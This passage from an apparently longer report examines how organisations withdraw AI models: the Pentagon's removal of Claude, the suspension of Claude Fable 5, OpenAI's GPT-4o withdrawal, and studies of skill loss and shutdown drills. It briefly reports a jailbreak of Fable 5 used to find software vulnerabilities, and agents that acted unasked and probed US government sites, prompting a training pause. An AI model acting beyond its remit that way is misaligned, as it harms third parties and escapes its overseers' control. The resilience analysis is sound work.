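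Civilian agencies had no such overlap. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. An agency can meet a deadline by stopping the work, so a quick shutdown isn't evidence that it has a fallback.

### Contractors who could not see Claude in their own software

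Hegseth's post barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts, but that still covered all the software contractors used for that work. Breaking Defense points out that a user may not realise an application relies on Claude, much like the insurer with its backup assistant.

The instructions also travelled slowly. Davies's second memo went out on 2 April, but the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which is less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which develops technology for the service, sent its contractors a formal notice on 9 July. The laboratory asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September, to leave itself time to process the changes before the department's deadline.

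By 9 July, 98 of the 180 days had passed. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the deadline from this notice had 23 days to search their systems and 54 to clear them. Davies's first memo had given contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors. An organisation planning a withdrawal should therefore allow for the time an order takes to reach the people who must carry it out.

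Finding every trace of Claude may be impossible. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, gave the example of a contractor that may be unable to rule out that its software contains open-source code that originated at Anthropic. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Turner expected a flurry of requests for exemptions. Only Davies could grant one, for critical national security work with no viable alternative, and the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. A unit that wanted to keep Claude had to explain what depended on it, so units that filed no request would have learned nothing about their dependencies from this process.

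Davies also told officials to prioritise removing Claude from the systems behind critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. That order makes sense if Claude itself is the danger, but not if the greater danger is a fallback that doesn't work, because an engineer running a failure test would start where a mistake does least harm. The department had to weigh both risks, and a unit that knew exactly what Claude did in its systems could have weighed them better.

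### Users who did not want to give it up

An inventory of which offices have Claude does not record how much time their staff have spent learning to use it. According to Air Force Times, some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement. Some delayed because they were still using Claude to create workflows, so the department's dependence on Claude was still growing in places during the phase-out. Developers did not want to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One IT contractor said that career IT staff hated the ban because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI.

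Some of the delay was reasonable because the courts were still considering the ban. An office that rebuilt everything at once might have had to undo the work, and Breaking Defense noted in July that a judge could require it to do so. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a new supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

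These habits affect how well the fallback works. One official said that some staff were now searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel. A dependency map could correctly list "analysts with Excel" as the substitute, but the analysts would get through much less work in a day. The slowdown lasted beyond the move to new models. In September, an official who paid for Claude privately told Vincent that 20 minutes with it at home equalled four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and the official blamed features missing from the government platform, including the ability to build agents.

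Experience with one model can also lead users to miss the next one's mistakes. Kahn studies automation bias, people's tendency to hand too much judgement to machines, and worries that it could get slightly worse early in a transition. Users who have learned where Claude goes wrong will keep checking for those mistakes, while the new model makes different ones. The most skilled users are most at risk, because they have built the most customised workflows and know Claude's weaknesses best. An organisation could reduce this risk by checking more of the new model's output in the first weeks, but would need extra staff to do so while everyone is already busy with the move.

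### How anyone could know that Claude was gone

The accounts from the last months are hard to reconcile. In September Michael described classified systems as nearly free of Claude. But the court's order of 27 August cites news reports that the Defense Department's National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in April. The judge wrote that "even now" the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas. The agency may have stopped using Mythos by September, its use may have been part of the remaining 10%, or Michael may not have counted it. He did not say what his figure was a percentage of, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

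The accuracy of a percentage also depends on how complete the list of uses is. If the department knew of 200 uses of Claude and had moved 180 off Claude, it could truthfully report 90%. If there were also 50 undiscovered uses, the real figure would be 180 out of 250, or 72%. Finding them would lower the reported figure, so officials with a deadline have little reason to look.

"Removed" also had no single definition. The Air Force laboratory asked for the removal of all of Anthropic's products and services. But government lawyers told the California court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under that reading, a weapons program could comply fully while its developers used Claude every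 day. Code that Claude has written also keeps running after Claude itself is removed.

The department relied on contractors to self-report through an online form and required them to certify compliance. Contractors are liable for false statements in a signed certificate, which encourages them to search carefully, but certification cannot reveal a use they don't know about.

Only the department and the companies hosting Claude could check whether it was still in use. When a customer reaches a model over the internet, the supplier can usually see from its own records whether requests are still arriving. But Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no direct view of how the department used the model.

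Blocking Claude and seeing what breaks would be a more convincing check. The Department of Homeland Security did part of this in March, when its leaders ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools. If the Defense Department blocked every known route to Claude for a day, any workflow that still needed it should fail, and engineers could trace the fault. The test would probably miss a workflow that runs once a quarter, or a tool that reaches Claude through a contractor's own cloud account. It would also not affect code that Claude had already written. The department would therefore need to decide which kinds of use it wanted to end before choosing a test that could detect them.

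### What an earlier map could have shown

The simplest and most useful entry on an earlier dependency map would have been that classified work had a single model and no approved substitute. Michael said in September that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the model could also have fallen behind its competitors. Approval can take many months, but the department could have started clearing a second supplier long before it needed one. It could also have asked Palantir which parts of Maven had prompts written for Claude, and required contractors to name the models in their products during contract negotiations.

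No dependency map could have shown that the courts would disagree, how many staff would stall, or whether users would be satisfied. It also couldn't have shown how long Palantir's rebuilding would take, since that depends on how the new model handles hundreds of small tasks. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, while the IT contractor who praised Claude complained that Grok often gave different answers to the same question.

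The department could have learned some of this from a small trial. In 2025, a team could have moved one Maven workflow to a second model for a week while engineers counted the prompts that needed rewriting, timed the repairs and asked the analysts what they missed about the original model. In early 2026, people who had never tried such a move guessed that it would take anywhere from three months to a year and a half. A trial would have given better evidence than those guesses, though not a reliable date for the whole department.

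## Two model withdrawals: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o

The Pentagon had seven months to replace Claude, which kept working in the meantime, but customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it on the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Anthropic had not planned the withdrawal. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 was planned, but the company partly reversed it within days because it had misjudged how attached some users were to the model.

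### From launch to cut-off

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on Thursday.

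Accounts of Friday differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Nolan's source close to Anthropic said that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw a threat. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Both models would still have been running when that deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. The formal order arrived almost three hours after the deadline and took effect at once, so the 90 minutes were not a grace period for complying with it.

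Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived. Two of the later times come from notices that the outage tracker IsDown copied in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The other three come from the software developer Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering.

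| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud business announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 9:57 p.m. | Willison's script gets its last reply |
| 9:59 p.m. | The script's next request fails |

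Stopping the model took 4 hours and 38 minutes from the order, and at least one customer could still use it for more than an hour after Anthropic announced its suspension. Anthropic did not explain the delay in its statements. Its executives talked to the administration after learning of the order, and other companies' clouds also offered the model, so access had to be cut off in more than one place. An organisation timing a shutdown should measure it from a customer's end, as Willison did.

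### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The government treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. An American could therefore lawfully have kept using Fable 5 in an office where a Canadian colleague could not.

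Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order left no time to build one. A user's internet address suggests where they are, and a bank card suggests where they bank, but neither establishes citizenship. Checking is harder still when the customer is a business. Suppose a company has built an internal assistant on Fable 5 for 400 staff, twelve of them foreign nationals. Anthropic may see only requests from the company's software, with nothing to identify the twelve. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that export controls can cover this kind of indirect access too.

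A mistake could also have had legal consequences. The Miami Herald reported that the government's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", although experts doubted that export rules cover remote access to a model.

Who lost access therefore depended on what Anthropic could find out about its users, as well as on whom the government wanted to exclude. Access returned more selectively. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 companies and agencies. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to partners it had chosen, so it could readmit them one organisation at a time. It had no such list for the general public. Fable 5 stayed off until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and came back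 on 1 July.

### What broke, and for whom

In Anthropic's own products, running sessions ended in errors and new sessions opened on another model. Users interrupted mid-conversation could start again with Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model.

Developers use Claude through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a model it names. After the cut-off, Willison's requests returned an error message that recommended Opus 4.8. A person can follow that recommendation, but a program fails unless its developer has written code to handle a missing model.

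Changing the model's name may take a minute, but someone first has to find where it is used. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their aliases, which are labels such as "latest" that stand in for a particular model's name. Software that automatically adopts the newest model could have started using Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone at the company choosing it. The firm also advised checking customer commitments, data restrictions and validation procedures before moving work to another model. A bank whose rules require it to validate every model would have to validate the replacement suggested in an error message before using it.

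Some customers reached Fable 5 through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to models from several companies. The web-hosting company Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return. Its competitor Netlify posted a notice at 4:25 a.m. on Saturday, more than six hours after Willison's access ended, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved on Monday, although Fable 5 remained unavailable for another two weeks, so calculating the length of the outage from such records would give two days.

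The recommended fallback, Opus 4.8, was also an Anthropic model, so customers who moved to it still depended on the company that had just lost its best model. At 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison's first failed request, Anthropic's status page recorded elevated errors on Opus 4.8, according to IsDown (2026). Users moving from Fable 5 could have caused them, but Opus 4.8 had also had errors earlier that week, and the record gives no cause. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that a fault affected several Claude models at once on 23 June.

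### The one measured effect

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treated the suspension as a natural experiment. It compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The data were pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the public site GitHub. Anthropic's coding tool can label these with the model that helped write them. Before the suspension, 82% of the first group's labelled pull requests named Fable 5. During it, fewer than 1% did, and about three quarters named Opus 4.8.

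Hua measured how many pull requests developers merged, meaning accepted into the project, within seven days. After removing day-to-day changes that both groups shared, the first group's merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the data are consistent with no effect. Developers did not slow down during the suspension either, opening 5.0 pull requests a day compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

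The study could hardly have found a large effect on merging, because the first group was already merging about 93% of its pull requests before the release and could gain only seven points. In a sample that Hua checked, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge mostly means that the author was satisfied. It does not show how long the work took or how many attempts it needed. The labelled pull requests were also only about 1% of the merged ones that Anthropic's tool had helped to create. The study is good evidence that these developers could carry on, but it does little to rule out losses such as slower work.

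After Fable 5 returned, only 27% of the first group's pull requests named it. The model had become somewhat less convenient to use, so the low share doesn't show that most developers had not missed it. Anthropic let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and charged for it separately after that. The company had also added a safeguard that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. However, more harmless coding requests were blocked than before, and these went to Opus 4.8 instead.

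Nobody appears to have published how many requests failed, how many hours customers lost or what the suspension cost them. Security leaders complained in an open letter that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Axios' *AI+*, 2026), which was their judgement rather than a measured loss. Their complaint is most plausible for Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities, so the partners using it had no equal substitute.

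### Why Fable 5 was an easy model to lose

Three days is too short for an organisation to become deeply dependent on a model. Few customers could have rebuilt a department around Fable 5 by 12 June, and no customer's staff could have lost skills by relying on it. Most could go back to what they had been doing before the launch. The Pentagon's developers, by contrast, had built prompts and workflows around Claude long before they had to remove it.

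Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That is how many could use it, and far fewer would have relied on it.

The continued availability of older models mattered just as much. If the order had covered every Claude model, software that switched to Opus 4.8 would have failed too. Customers would have needed a different supplier, probably with a new contract and rewritten prompts. The small effect Hua found is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a major AI company had to withdraw all its models, or if a model disappeared after two years of use. The suspension is a better guide to the first few hours of a stop, when customers are finding out which of their programs used the model and who can change them.

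### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o and brings it back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was 15 months old and had long been ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to replace it and several other models so that users would no longer have to pick from a confusing menu. The company had chosen the date and prepared the replacement, but it gave users no advance notice.

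Many of them objected immediately. Some had built their writing or work around GPT-4o. Others thought of it as a companion and found GPT-5 cold. The replacement also wasn't working properly when users first compared it with GPT-4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the system for switching between versions of GPT-5 had been broken for part of the first day, which made the model seem much less capable.

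The next day Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and by 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, but not for those with free accounts. Altman wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models that users depended on had been a mistake, and that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

OpenAI had protected software that depended on GPT-4o by keeping the model available through the API, but it had misjudged how much people using ChatGPT directly would mind losing it. Usage records could not have shown this because GPT-4o was the default, so the records could not separate people who loved it from people who had never thought about it. Test scores would not have helped either, because GPT-5 was a good substitute for a student stuck on an algebra problem but not for someone who wanted GPT-4o's particular warmth.

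A small shutdown drill might have revealed the problem. OpenAI could have moved 1% of accounts to GPT-5 for a week before the launch, with a button to switch back, and counted how many people pressed it. This would have made it harder to keep GPT-5 secret, but OpenAI could have tested reactions to another substitute instead.

Attachment can also be a reason to withdraw a model. In the same post, Altman worried that some people might rely on ChatGPT in ways that were bad for them in the long run. If a company found that a model was harming its most attached users, they would benefit most from its withdrawal but could also be hurt most if it happened suddenly. They would need notice and perhaps help from a person, which the company would have to plan in advance.

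OpenAI gave more warning the second time. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but the company went ahead. Even that small share amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure also excluded free users who would have chosen GPT-4o if OpenAI had let them, and it didn't measure how much each person would lose. Fifteen days is enough to copy out old prompts, but Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and some users must have expected more.

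### Waiting or rebuilding

| | Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to customers | About an hour at most | None |
| Fallback | Opus 4.8, which many already used | GPT-5, new that day |
| Software using the API | Failed until customers changed it | Kept working |
| Who could reverse the stop | The government | OpenAI |
| Time until return | 19 days | Up to five days, for paying users only |
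| What the company lacked | A way to separate users by nationality | A good estimate of users' attachment |

Both models could come back quickly because both companies still had them. Anthropic needed the government's permission to restore Claude Fable 5, while OpenAI only had to reverse its own decision to withdraw GPT-4o. A customer who has just lost a model may not know how long the withdrawal will last, and has to decide whether to wait or to rebuild around a substitute.

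Suppose a firm loses $1,000 for each day it goes without a model, and that testing and installing a substitute would cost $10,000 and end the losses at once. The substitute is worthwhile only if the model would otherwise be gone for more than ten days. A firm that waited would have lost $5,000 in a five-day stop like GPT-4o's, half the cost of a substitute, and $19,000 in a 19-day stop like Fable 5's, almost twice the cost. If the firm had already tested a substitute and switching cost only $500, it could have switched on the first day without having to guess what the government or OpenAI would do next.

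### A halt in 35 seconds

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models, amid reports of AI agents acting in ways nobody had asked for (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause ended on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Deciding to give the order can take much longer. Under the procedure that Fortune (2026) described in August, monitoring tools had up to 30 minutes to raise an alert, and staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The speed of a halt also does not indicate how much disruption it will cause. Pausing a training run delays OpenAI's own research, but no pharmacy or claims department relies on a model that is still in training. Halting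 a model that hospitals used every day could cause far more disruption, even if the halt were equally fast.

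## What studies measured when people lost an AI tool

Many shutdown plans rely on people to do the work while an AI system is off. How well they can do it depends partly on how using the system has affected their skills. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 came too soon after its launch to show such effects, but researchers have studied software developers, investors, doctors and students who lost AI tools after using them for anywhere from a single lesson to several months.

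### Immediate loss, recovery and lost skill

Suppose an insurer's staff each checked 40 claims a day before the firm bought an AI tool, and 100 a day with it. When the firm switches the tool off, each person checks 20 on the first day and 34 a day two weeks later. Staff at another branch, which never had the tool, still check 40 each a day.

Output falls from 100 claims a day to 20, an *immediate loss* of 80. It then rises to 34, a *recovery* of 14, as staff find the old forms, ask colleagues for help or switch to another tool. The *lost skill* is the remaining gap, since they still handle 6 fewer claims a day than the other branch.

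If the tool came back after one day, the insurer would see only the fall from 100 claims to 20. Sixty of the 80 lost claims represent the tool's help, which anyone would lose. The other 20 combine lost skill and first-day confusion, which one day is too short to separate. Staff can also put difficult claims aside until the tool returns, so nobody finds out whether they can still handle them. Even after two weeks, the gap of 6 may understate what staff had forgotten, because they have been practising again.

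Comparing staff with their own past has a different weakness. If claims have become more complicated since the firm bought the tool, staff may check fewer than 40 a day without having forgotten anything. Comparing the two branches avoids this mistake because the other branch would slow down too.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Economists compared how work changed in Italy and in neighbouring countries over the same days, so that anything affecting all of them, such as the approach of Easter, would cancel out.

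In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 GitHub users and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. They measured output by releases, which are versions of a program ready for other people to download. The chance that a developer published a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity did not change significantly.

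The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant overall effect on output. However, Italian developers' daily chance of closing at least one issue (a reported bug or request) fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%.

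Developers with newer accounts became slightly more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing productive work on a given day rose about two percentage points from an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and beginners may have lost time on them. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. Today's models are much better at programming, so a ban now would probably hurt developers' productivity more.

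Account age is only a rough guide to experience, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a rival programming tool. Some also got around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises the user's location. *Beyond Code* (2025), which also studied developers during the ban, estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban, and notes that VPN use could have weakened the measured effect. If a third of the developers kept using ChatGPT and their productivity didn't change, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 13% among the rest (8.7 ÷ ⅔).

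Workarounds can spoil a shutdown drill in the same way. If staff quietly open another chatbot on their phones, managers will wrongly conclude that staff can do the work without AI. Organisers should block other AI tools, or at least record who uses them.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreigners, and forecasts became less accurate.

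### ChatGPT outages and share trading

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly when ChatGPT went down unexpectedly during market hours. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of it.

The study covered eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles published by the researchers' university give different figures for the fall in trading. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports about 10%, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports about 6%. According to Chong, trading dropped markedly only about 30 minutes into an outage, so a 20-minute test would have missed most of the effect.

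*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) used 21 complete ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 to study small investors, comparing each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Across 2,340 US stocks, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%.

It is less clear whether the outages did any harm. In one study, prices swung about 9% less during ChatGPT outages and trading became slightly cheaper, perhaps because ChatGPT had been leading many small investors to make the same trades. But *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices took longer to reflect new information during outages. An organisation that measures only how much work its staff do could count a fall in activity as harm even when it came from staff making fewer bad decisions.

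Cheng and colleagues could not follow individual investors, and neither could He, so they could not tell who had switched to another AI tool. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions usually have several, so the fear that one outage would shut down the market was unwarranted. The outages also ended too soon for anyone to measure lost skill.

### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

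Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

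Over-reliance on the AI is a plausible explanation, but other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a significant fall after adjusting for age and sex. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, perhaps partly because those early rates were high by chance.

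Even on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, more than on days without AI but less than before the centres had it. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive in general, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Centres that had not adopted AI would have made a useful comparison. If their rate had also fallen by four points that winter, AI could explain only two points of the six-point fall on days without AI.

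The missed growths may not have been the most dangerous ones, because the average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But doctors found so few advanced adenomas that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages measure different things.

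| Patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss of skill among either the experienced or the less experienced doctors. Their results don't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five percentage points. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period, and all of them had months of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

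Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital that switched off its AI would do worst in the first days or weeks, and people running a drill should report results from that period separately from later results.

There is little other evidence. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that those who had trained with AI later performed better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study,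 the Polish one.

### Students who lost their AI tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison with people who never had the tool. The experiment involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each maths session, pupils practised problems and then took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that teachers had helped design, or with only their notes and textbook. There were four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

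Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better on the practice problems than those with no AI, but 17% worse on the exam. Many had asked it for solutions and copied them. The teachers' version encouraged pupils to work through the problems themselves. Pupils who used it scored 127% better than those with no AI on the practice problems and about the same on the exam.

Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, differences between the pupils are unlikely to explain the result. But the exam came right after the practice, so the study did not measure how quickly the pupils could have caught up. The pupils also failed to learn something new, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost a skill they already had. The pupils are most like staff who join after the AI arrives, have never done the job without it, and so would have no old skill to recover in a shutdown.

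The pupils with the ordinary chatbot told Bastani and colleagues that they did not think they had learned less. An employer therefore can't find out whether its staff could manage without AI just by asking them, which is all it does in a tabletop exercise.

### What a shutdown drill should measure

The Polish centres performed 74% more colonoscopies in the second period but found adenomas in a smaller share of patients, a decline that a count of finished work would have missed. A drill should therefore measure quality as well as speed. An insurer could mix old claims with known answers into the day's work and count how many its staff get wrong. Reviewers could check a sample of the other claims without knowing which ones staff had handled without AI.

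The drill should also run for several shifts, ideally including a night and a weekend. The insurer can then record the immediate loss on the first day and the recovery over the following days. It would also measure whether staff can keep up the pace, which its backlog calculation currently assumes.

Small changes in quality take much longer to detect. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of colonoscopies it needs in each group is about

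7.84 × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 813

A clinic that performed 20 colonoscopies a day would need eight weeks without AI, plus an equal number of colonoscopies for comparison. It would need fewer cases if every doctor watched the same recordings, because differences between patients would no longer affect the results. However, recordings do not test how well a doctor steers the camera.

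A drill should use the staff who would normally be on duty, because the effects of having or losing AI varied with experience. In Italy, newer developers gained slightly from losing ChatGPT while experienced ones closed fewer issues, and in Norway only the less experienced doctors benefited from AI. A manager who fills the drill with veterans will learn only how well the firm could cope while those veterans still work there. Picking the date at random and using whoever is on the rota that day would avoid this.

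Finally, the drill needs a comparison group. If the insurer randomly chooses half its staff to lose the tool for a week, it can compare them with the other half, who face the same busy days and difficult claims. This measures the immediate drop in performance but not lost skill, because both halves have been using the tool. To measure lost skill, the insurer needs staff who have never used it, and after a few years there may be none left. It could keep one small team working without the tool from the start, or test all its staff before the tool arrives and again later with an equally difficult test.

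### Proving the fallback before AI takes over

One proposal would require operators to prove that people can run a process without AI before AI takes it over. A chemical plant might have to bring a unit under stable manual control within 30 minutes of switching off the AI, then run it safely for 72 hours. It would also have to specify when staff must switch the AI off and give somebody on each shift the authority to do it. After a shutdown, the AI would at first only advise, while people stayed in control.

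Staff are in good practice before the AI arrives, so passing this test once would be weak evidence of how they would perform in later years. The early test is useful mainly as a baseline for measuring how far performance slips, and the operator would have to repeat it as people leave and skills fade.

The main objection to regular practice without AI is that it costs money and can harm people. In a Danish trial, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't, according to *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*. At these rates, if a hospital there examined 1,000 patients a year and switched the AI off for 50 of them to keep doctors in practice, the doctors would miss adenomas in about six more patients (50 × 0.125) than if they had used AI for everyone.

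Those six patients lose out so that doctors perform better in a shutdown. If practice prevented the whole six-point fall seen in Poland, it would benefit six patients for every 100 examined during a shutdown. Practice would therefore help at least as many patients as it harmed only if the hospital expected to examine about 104 or more patients a year without AI (6.25 ÷ 0.06). That would take more than five weeks, and few hospitals should expect to be without AI for that long. Even this may overstate the benefit of practice during shutdowns, since AI may not have caused the whole Polish fall and 50 patients a year may not be enough to prevent it. However, the calculation leaves out the value of skilled doctors who can catch the AI's mistakes on ordinary days. Norway's experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so practising without it would do their patients little or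 no harm.

Operators can often maintain staff skills without giving up the AI's help. A claims handler could decide every tenth claim before seeing the AI's recommendation, which takes extra time but still lets the AI catch mistakes. The teachers' version of the chatbot in Turkey suggests that a tool's design can also prevent much of the harm. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US aviation regulator has advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot. Pilots can also rehearse failures in a simulator without endangering passengers.

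How much live practice makes sense therefore depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A department that handles small insurance claims can practise on real ones, because it can correct a wrong payment the next day. A hospital should do more of its practice on recordings, and a chemical plant on a simulator. Both would still need an occasional short live drill, with the AI on standby, to check that people perform as well on the real job as they do in training.

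## Failure injection, from Netflix's servers to AI agents

A program that switches to a backup when an AI model fails may go unused for months. In that time a password can expire or a supplier can change the backup, and nobody notices until the model fails. Failure injection can reveal such faults early.

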